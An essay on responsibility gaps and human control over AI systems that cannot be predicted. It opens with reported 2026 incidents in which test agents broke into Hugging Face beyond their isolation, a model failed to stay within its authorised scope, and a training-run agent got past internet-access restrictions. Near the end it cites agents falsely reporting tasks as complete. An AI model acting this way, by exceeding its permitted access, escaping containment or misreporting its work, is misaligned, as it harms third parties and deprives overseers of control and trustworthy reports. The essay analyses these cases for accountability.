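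In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage by Fortune, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

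Companies usually limit the damage from a bad idea by testing it on a few people first. This doesn't work if the system being tested can act outside the test. The July test failed in this way, and the people running it also didn't know they had caused the damage until after the victim announced it.

Two months later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. As with GPT-4o, the company still had its earlier models, but this time it found the problem before the public used the new one. The main consequence was a delayed product. OpenAI could measure the model's behaviour instead of forecasting it, but it had to know that staying within the authorised scope was worth testing, which was easy to foresee after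 July.

These events give some support to both Wentworth and Christiano. People noticed a serious failure, survived it, and could learn from it before dealing with more capable systems. But containment remained a problem. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The escape happened during training, so a rule that allows only well-tested models to be released would not have prevented it.

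Before July, OpenAI foresaw that it would need to isolate the agents, though it could not have predicted which company they would attack if the isolation failed. It had no way to detect such a failure within hours.

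## Whether engineers control systems they cannot predict

According to a long-standing argument, nobody is responsible for the damage OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, because OpenAI could not have predicted the agents' actions and so did not control them.

### Lifts that learn

The best-known version of this argument is in *The responsibility gap* by the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004). He says we hold people responsible only for what they control. If someone uses a product as the manual describes, she controls it because she knows how it will behave. She is therefore at fault if she burns down her house with a candle, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode. When a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour depends more and more on the people and places it encounters, and neither the manufacturer nor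 the user can predict it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does, which he calls a responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, but he thinks that is unrealistic.

One of his examples is an office tower whose lifts learn by trial and error when and where people want to travel. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

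The manufacturer is in much the same position as the feed engineer. It can't predict what will happen on one ride, but it can be confident about many thousands of rides together. Matthias says in a footnote that even if we know 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible. This is fair for the executive, but the manufacturer can control the average wait without guaranteeing any single one. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss cancers very rarely, which meant more false alarms. They can't predict which healthy patients will get a false alarm, but they chose which kind of mistake would be more common.

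Matthias also tends to treat being unable to predict a machine and being unable to intervene as the same thing. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, and nobody would blame her. The vehicle does not learn, and the technician lacks control because she can hardly see and her signals take 20 minutes to arrive. With a clear view and a quick connection, she could control even a vehicle that sometimes swerved without warning.

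Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, attribute to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci the view that people may even choose less predictable machines to gain control. For instance, a building's owner who installs lifts that learn gives up knowing where each lift will stop next in exchange for shorter queues.

Matthias has not softened his view. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that the responsibility gap is widening into an "abyss" as people rely on more AI that they cannot predict. In the same article, the philosopher John Danaher answers that such gaps are sometimes welcome, without disputing that they exist. He argues that a doctor with one ventilator and two patients has no good option, and that leaving the choice to a machine might spare her a moral burden. Matthias replies that it would be better to roll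 dice, since a machine's choice only looks impartial.

### Machines more intelligent than their makers

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people could never fully control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, particularly one that keeps improving itself. But he calls a simple program that plays noughts and crosses "in every sense fully controllable". Anyone can check every line of such a program.

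Much of Yampolskiy's case has little to do with prediction. He asks how people could stay *safely* in control, and imagines a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. One car brakes at once, in the middle of the motorway. Another waits until it can pull over safely. A third guesses that she needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. A fourth takes her to the gym without an order, because it believes a workout would do her good. Yampolskiy thinks leaving people in charge is unsafe, because their orders may be foolish or malicious. But if the machine decides, people are not in charge, so he concludes that we can't have both control and safety.

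This overlooks how much the passenger can do in the middle cases. If she tells the third car that she only wanted to take a photograph and it then stops, she has controlled it by correcting it.

Yampolskiy also offers a paradox in which someone orders an obedient machine to "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has not done as asked. The paradox shows only that no machine can carry out orders that contradict themselves. That is not a lack of control, since a pilot controls her plane even though she can't make it climb and dive at once.

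Yampolskiy brings unpredictability into his case when he asks what it would take to guarantee good behaviour. He cites Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, two critics of the idea of "friendly" AI, who think that its criteria work only for someone with "great powers of prediction" and certainty about how to value the possible outcomes. In another paper, *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that nobody can consistently predict the individual decisions of a more intelligent system, because anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent.

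Someone who can't predict a system's decisions may still be able to predict and control the result. A beginner who lets a chess program play for her can't foresee its moves, but she can be almost certain that it will beat her neighbour. If she would rather let him win, she can set the program to its weakest level. She can control who wins only because the program pursues the goal she chose and a game of chess has few side effects, and nobody could take either condition for granted with a superintelligence.

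Much also depends on the word "fully", because Yampolskiy concludes that AI can become safer but never perfectly safe. If control comes in degrees, this leaves room for a great deal of it. He replies that partial safety isn't enough when a mistake could end human existence. He has a point, since even a small risk of ruin becomes a large one when people take it often enough. But this gives no reason to deny that people control systems whose mistakes they can notice and survive.

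### Three outcomes for one engineer

The feed engineer's system is far from superintelligent. How much of it she controls depends on the outcome. She might control how one change affects her metric, whether the metric rises over a year, or which post a user named Maria sees first on Tuesday morning.

Suppose she is about to give comments more weight. She decides whether users get the new ranking, but their reactions determine its effect on the metric. In the earlier calculation, an idea had a 37.5 per cent chance of producing a real gain, not much lower than Rose's 43 per cent on his putts. But Rose's rate reflects his skill at the putt in front of him. The engineer could swap this idea for any other on her list without changing her chances, so she contributes less to the success of any one change. She also knows only that testing the change is a means of finding out whether it raises the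 metric, not that giving comments more weight is a means of raising it.

By the same calculation, she is almost certain to raise the metric over a year, so she has a high degree of control on Shepherd's account. If she knows that her testing procedure works, she also has knowledge of the means. If control required a forecast of each change, she would still control nothing, which is hard to believe of someone who can raise the metric year after year.

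But she controls the difference her changes make, not the level of the metric. Suppose a rival app cuts the average from 4.3 days a week to 3.5, and her changes add 0.3. The metric ends the year at 3.8, lower than it started, even though her changes raised it.

If the engineer wanted Maria to see her cousin's holiday photo first, adjusting the weights would be an unreliable way to do it, and would rearrange millions of other feeds as well. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that a ranking model usually scores only the posts that a simpler program has already picked out. Other programs suggest accounts to follow or look for harmful posts, and hand-written rules stop the feed from repeating itself. Maria's feed also depends on her own history. In a simulation in the essay, a system had favoured certain accounts in the past, and people had followed those accounts so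 often that a feed showing only the newest posts from followed accounts would still have favoured them.

The engineer could instead write a rule that puts the photo at the top for Maria alone. The rule would nearly always work, and she would know that. In practice she has no intentions about Maria's feed, so she doesn't use this power.

Maria's feed is easier to forecast than the metric. A second before Maria opens the app, the engineer could run the software on her data and see which post would come first. To predict that a week ahead, the engineer would also have to know what Maria's friends were going to write. The table shows what each account implies.

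| Control requires | Effect of one untested change | Metric over a year | Maria's first post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable success | Little control | High control | Little through the weights, nearly full through a special rule |
| Knowledge of the means | Little or none | Control, if she knows that the procedure works | None through the weights, control through a special rule |
| A forecast of each change | None | None | Control only if she works out the result beforehand |

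On all three accounts, she has little or no control over an untested change and can control Maria's feed by a special rule. The accounts differ mainly about the year, and there the first two differ only over the recruit with the manual.

### Control as one of two conditions

Suppose Maria's feed keeps showing her posts about extreme diets, and she becomes ill. We may ask whether the feed's engineer is to blame, as well as whether the engineer controlled the feed. On the usual view in philosophy, which the Blog of the APA (2023) summarises, a person is responsible for something only if she controlled the actions that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. Philosophers call these the control condition and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition. Suppose a man waters his neighbour's roses from a can that somebody has secretly filled with weedkiller. He controls his watering,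 but we don't blame him for the dead roses, because he couldn't have known about the weedkiller.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) sets out the best-known theory of the control that responsibility requires, which they call guidance control. A person has it when she acts from her own mechanism, roughly her own way of reaching decisions, and this mechanism responds to reasons. She need not be able to bring about a different result. In one of their examples, Sally is learning to drive in a car with two sets of controls. She turns right, but if she had started to do anything else, her instructor would have turned the car right himself. On Dennett's definition, Sally doesn't control the car's direction, because she can't make it go left. Fischer and Ravizza think she has enough control for responsibility because she guides the car to the right.

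The feed engineer has guidance control over releasing a change, because she would have kept the old ranking if the test result had been bad. Fischer and Ravizza hold that control over a consequence also requires the consequence to depend in the right way on what the person did. Maria might not have seen the diet posts under the old ranking, so the engineer seems to have guidance control over Maria's seeing them, although she has never heard of Maria.

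Guidance control is weaker than the power to bring about the outcome one intends. A gunner who aims badly still has guidance control over where his shell lands. The theory can define control this broadly because its knowledge condition excuses people who could not have known what would follow. If we divide responsibility in this way, foresight matters more to blame than to control.

Matthias takes his notion of control from Fischer and Ravizza, but he includes in it knowledge of the particular facts surrounding one's action, which they treat as a separate condition for responsibility. On their view, the lift manufacturer's lack of foresight does not show that it lacked control over building and selling lifts that learn. If nobody is to blame for the executive's wait, that may be because nobody could have known about it.

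Recent work makes a similar separation. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the idea of a responsibility gap distracts from "control gaps", where the causal control someone has differs from the control they morally ought to have. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the idea with two others, one for cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame and one for cases where the wrong people have control. Both problems could arise with the lifts. It may be unclear whether the software company or the building's owner is at fault. Even if that is clear, the caretaker who hears the executive shouting may have no button to call a lift to his floor. A better forecast would solve neither problem, but adding the button would solve the second.

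### Levy and Sher on awareness

Neil Levy rejects this division. In *Hard Luck* (2011) he argues that control itself requires knowledge, so someone does not control an outcome if she is unaware that her action will bring it about. If a guest faces ten unmarked switches, one of which turns on the garden lights, she could turn them on by flipping the right one, but it seems odd to say that she controls them until she finds out which switch it is. Similarly, the man with the weedkiller controls his watering but not the death of the roses.

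The guest can learn what each switch does by trying it, and she then controls the lights, so the example does not show that she has to predict a switch's effect before she first touches it. The feed engineer likewise learns what a change does by testing it. An untested change is like an unmarked switch, but when she releases a tested one, she is aware that it has raised the metric. The recruit is also aware of this each time, even if she has never wondered whether the whole procedure works. Levy's condition may therefore be easier for the recruit to meet than the requirement that she know the procedure is a means to the goal.

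His main opponent on awareness is George Sher, who discusses people who do harm because they forget something. In one case, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she fetches her children from school. This usually takes a few minutes, but this time she gets drawn into a long dispute with the staff and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She is not aware at the time that she is doing anything wrong. Most people would still blame her, and Sher thinks they are right. In *Who Knew?* (2009) he argues that we can be responsible for a lapse if we had evidence that should have alerted us and our own attitudes and character explain why it didn't.

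Levy answered an earlier version of this argument in 2008. He thinks we control an action only if consciousness played some part in producing it, directly or indirectly. On his reading, Sher has described responsibility without control, rather than a kind of control that works without awareness.

Suppose that complaints about the diet posts had sat in the engineer's inbox for a month, and she had skimmed past them because she cared only about the metric. Sher could blame her for Maria's illness. Levy would ask whether she had ever knowingly done something that led to the lapse, such as deciding to ignore complaints. Whether or not she is to blame, she seems to have had no more control over Maria's illness during that month than if the complaints had never reached her. But she could have gained some control much more easily, since she only had to read her messages.

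### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

Levy's question about earlier choices is common in theories of responsibility. A driver who is too drunk to steer has little control over the car when it hits someone. We still blame him because he chose to drink before driving, when he was sober and could foresee the danger. Philosophers call this tracing, and it would let us blame engineers for what their systems do today if the engineers could have foreseen it when they built them.

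Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often couldn't have foreseen what their earlier choices would lead to. In his example, the teenage Jeff notices that rude boys are more popular with girls and deliberately makes himself like them. Many years later, as a manager, he has to dismiss some employees and does it very rudely. By then his rudeness comes naturally to him. If we trace his behavior back to the teenager's choice, we have to ask whether he could have foreseen that it would lead him to humiliate these employees, and clearly he couldn't.

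Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that this requires too much detail. The young Jeff couldn't foresee the dismissals, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and that is enough for tracing.

Their reply also helps with learning machines. Suppose the lifts in Matthias's tower carry 10,000 people a day, and one ride in 100,000 goes badly wrong. The manufacturer can't know who will be stranded, but it can expect about 36 such rides a year. The statistical forecast that Matthias dismissed in his footnote may be what lets us trace the executive's wait back to the decision to sell the lifts. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

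It is hard to say how specific a forecast must be for an engineer to be responsible for a harm. Anyone who builds anything can foresee that something will go wrong for somebody, and blaming people on that basis would make every manufacturer guilty of every accident. A reasonable standard would require that the engineer could have foreseen the kind of harm and roughly how likely it was. The case of the sycophantic GPT-4o clearly meets that standard, since OpenAI had already discussed the risk. But the standard would not hold engineers responsible for an entirely new kind of harm.

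Gong (2025) proposes a form of tracing that does not seem to require foresight of the harm. When nobody appears to be responsible, Gong would assign responsibility primarily to the people who voluntarily exercised the earlier control that made the situation uncontrollable and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. Under this rule, the company that sold the learning lifts would be primarily responsible, whatever it foresaw. The rule sounds fair as a way to decide who should bear the costs, but it is less convincing as a way to assign blame, since expecting to profit from something does not make anyone guilty of its unforeseeable effects.

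### Answering for what one did not foresee

Some philosophers try to close the gap by asking for something less than blame. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we would be appalled if he drove off saying it had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. Kiener calls this strict answerability. It applies to anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against, no matter how careful they were or how little they could foresee.

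He applies it to Carol, an engineer who has rigorously tested the software of a self-driving car, and Dan, who operates the car and has adjusted its settings. The car speeds up unexpectedly and crashes. Each contributed to the crash and neither was careless. Kiener holds that each must answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. He concludes that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few.

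This doesn't refute all of Matthias's argument. He was mainly asking who deserves blame or should pay, and Kiener agrees that Carol and Dan deserve no blame. But it does show that engineers aren't entitled to disregard what their systems do just because they couldn't foresee it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents. The head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of her messages an hour, so she can't approve each one. Before it starts, she specifies what it is for, what it may not do, what it should take into account and when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, Baum and colleagues would ask whether her instructions suited her role, and whether she inspected the agent's work and revised her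 instructions often enough for the risks involved, rather than whether she foresaw or controlled that message.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for "meaningful human control". First, the system's behaviour has to track the relevant people's reasons, so that it would change if those reasons changed. Second, someone involved in designing or operating the system has to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. The first condition resembles guidance control with a machine as part of the mechanism. Neither condition requires predicting particular outputs, although the second requires some idea of what kinds of output to expect.

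The group leader's routine of specifying, inspecting and revising looks much like the feed engineer's testing, but the two inspect different things. Suppose the agent turns down meetings for the group leader, each time for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned down are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would not object to any one refusal, but she objects to the pattern, and she realises that her instructions never mentioned students only when she sees it. The engineer checks only whether a number went up. If she also sometimes read a sample of feeds, she might notice the diet posts without having thought of them in advance.

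Such inspection helps only if the records are accurate. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers probed live agents for weaknesses, and some agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. Baum and colleagues think people should put off using a high-risk agent if nobody can inspect it properly.
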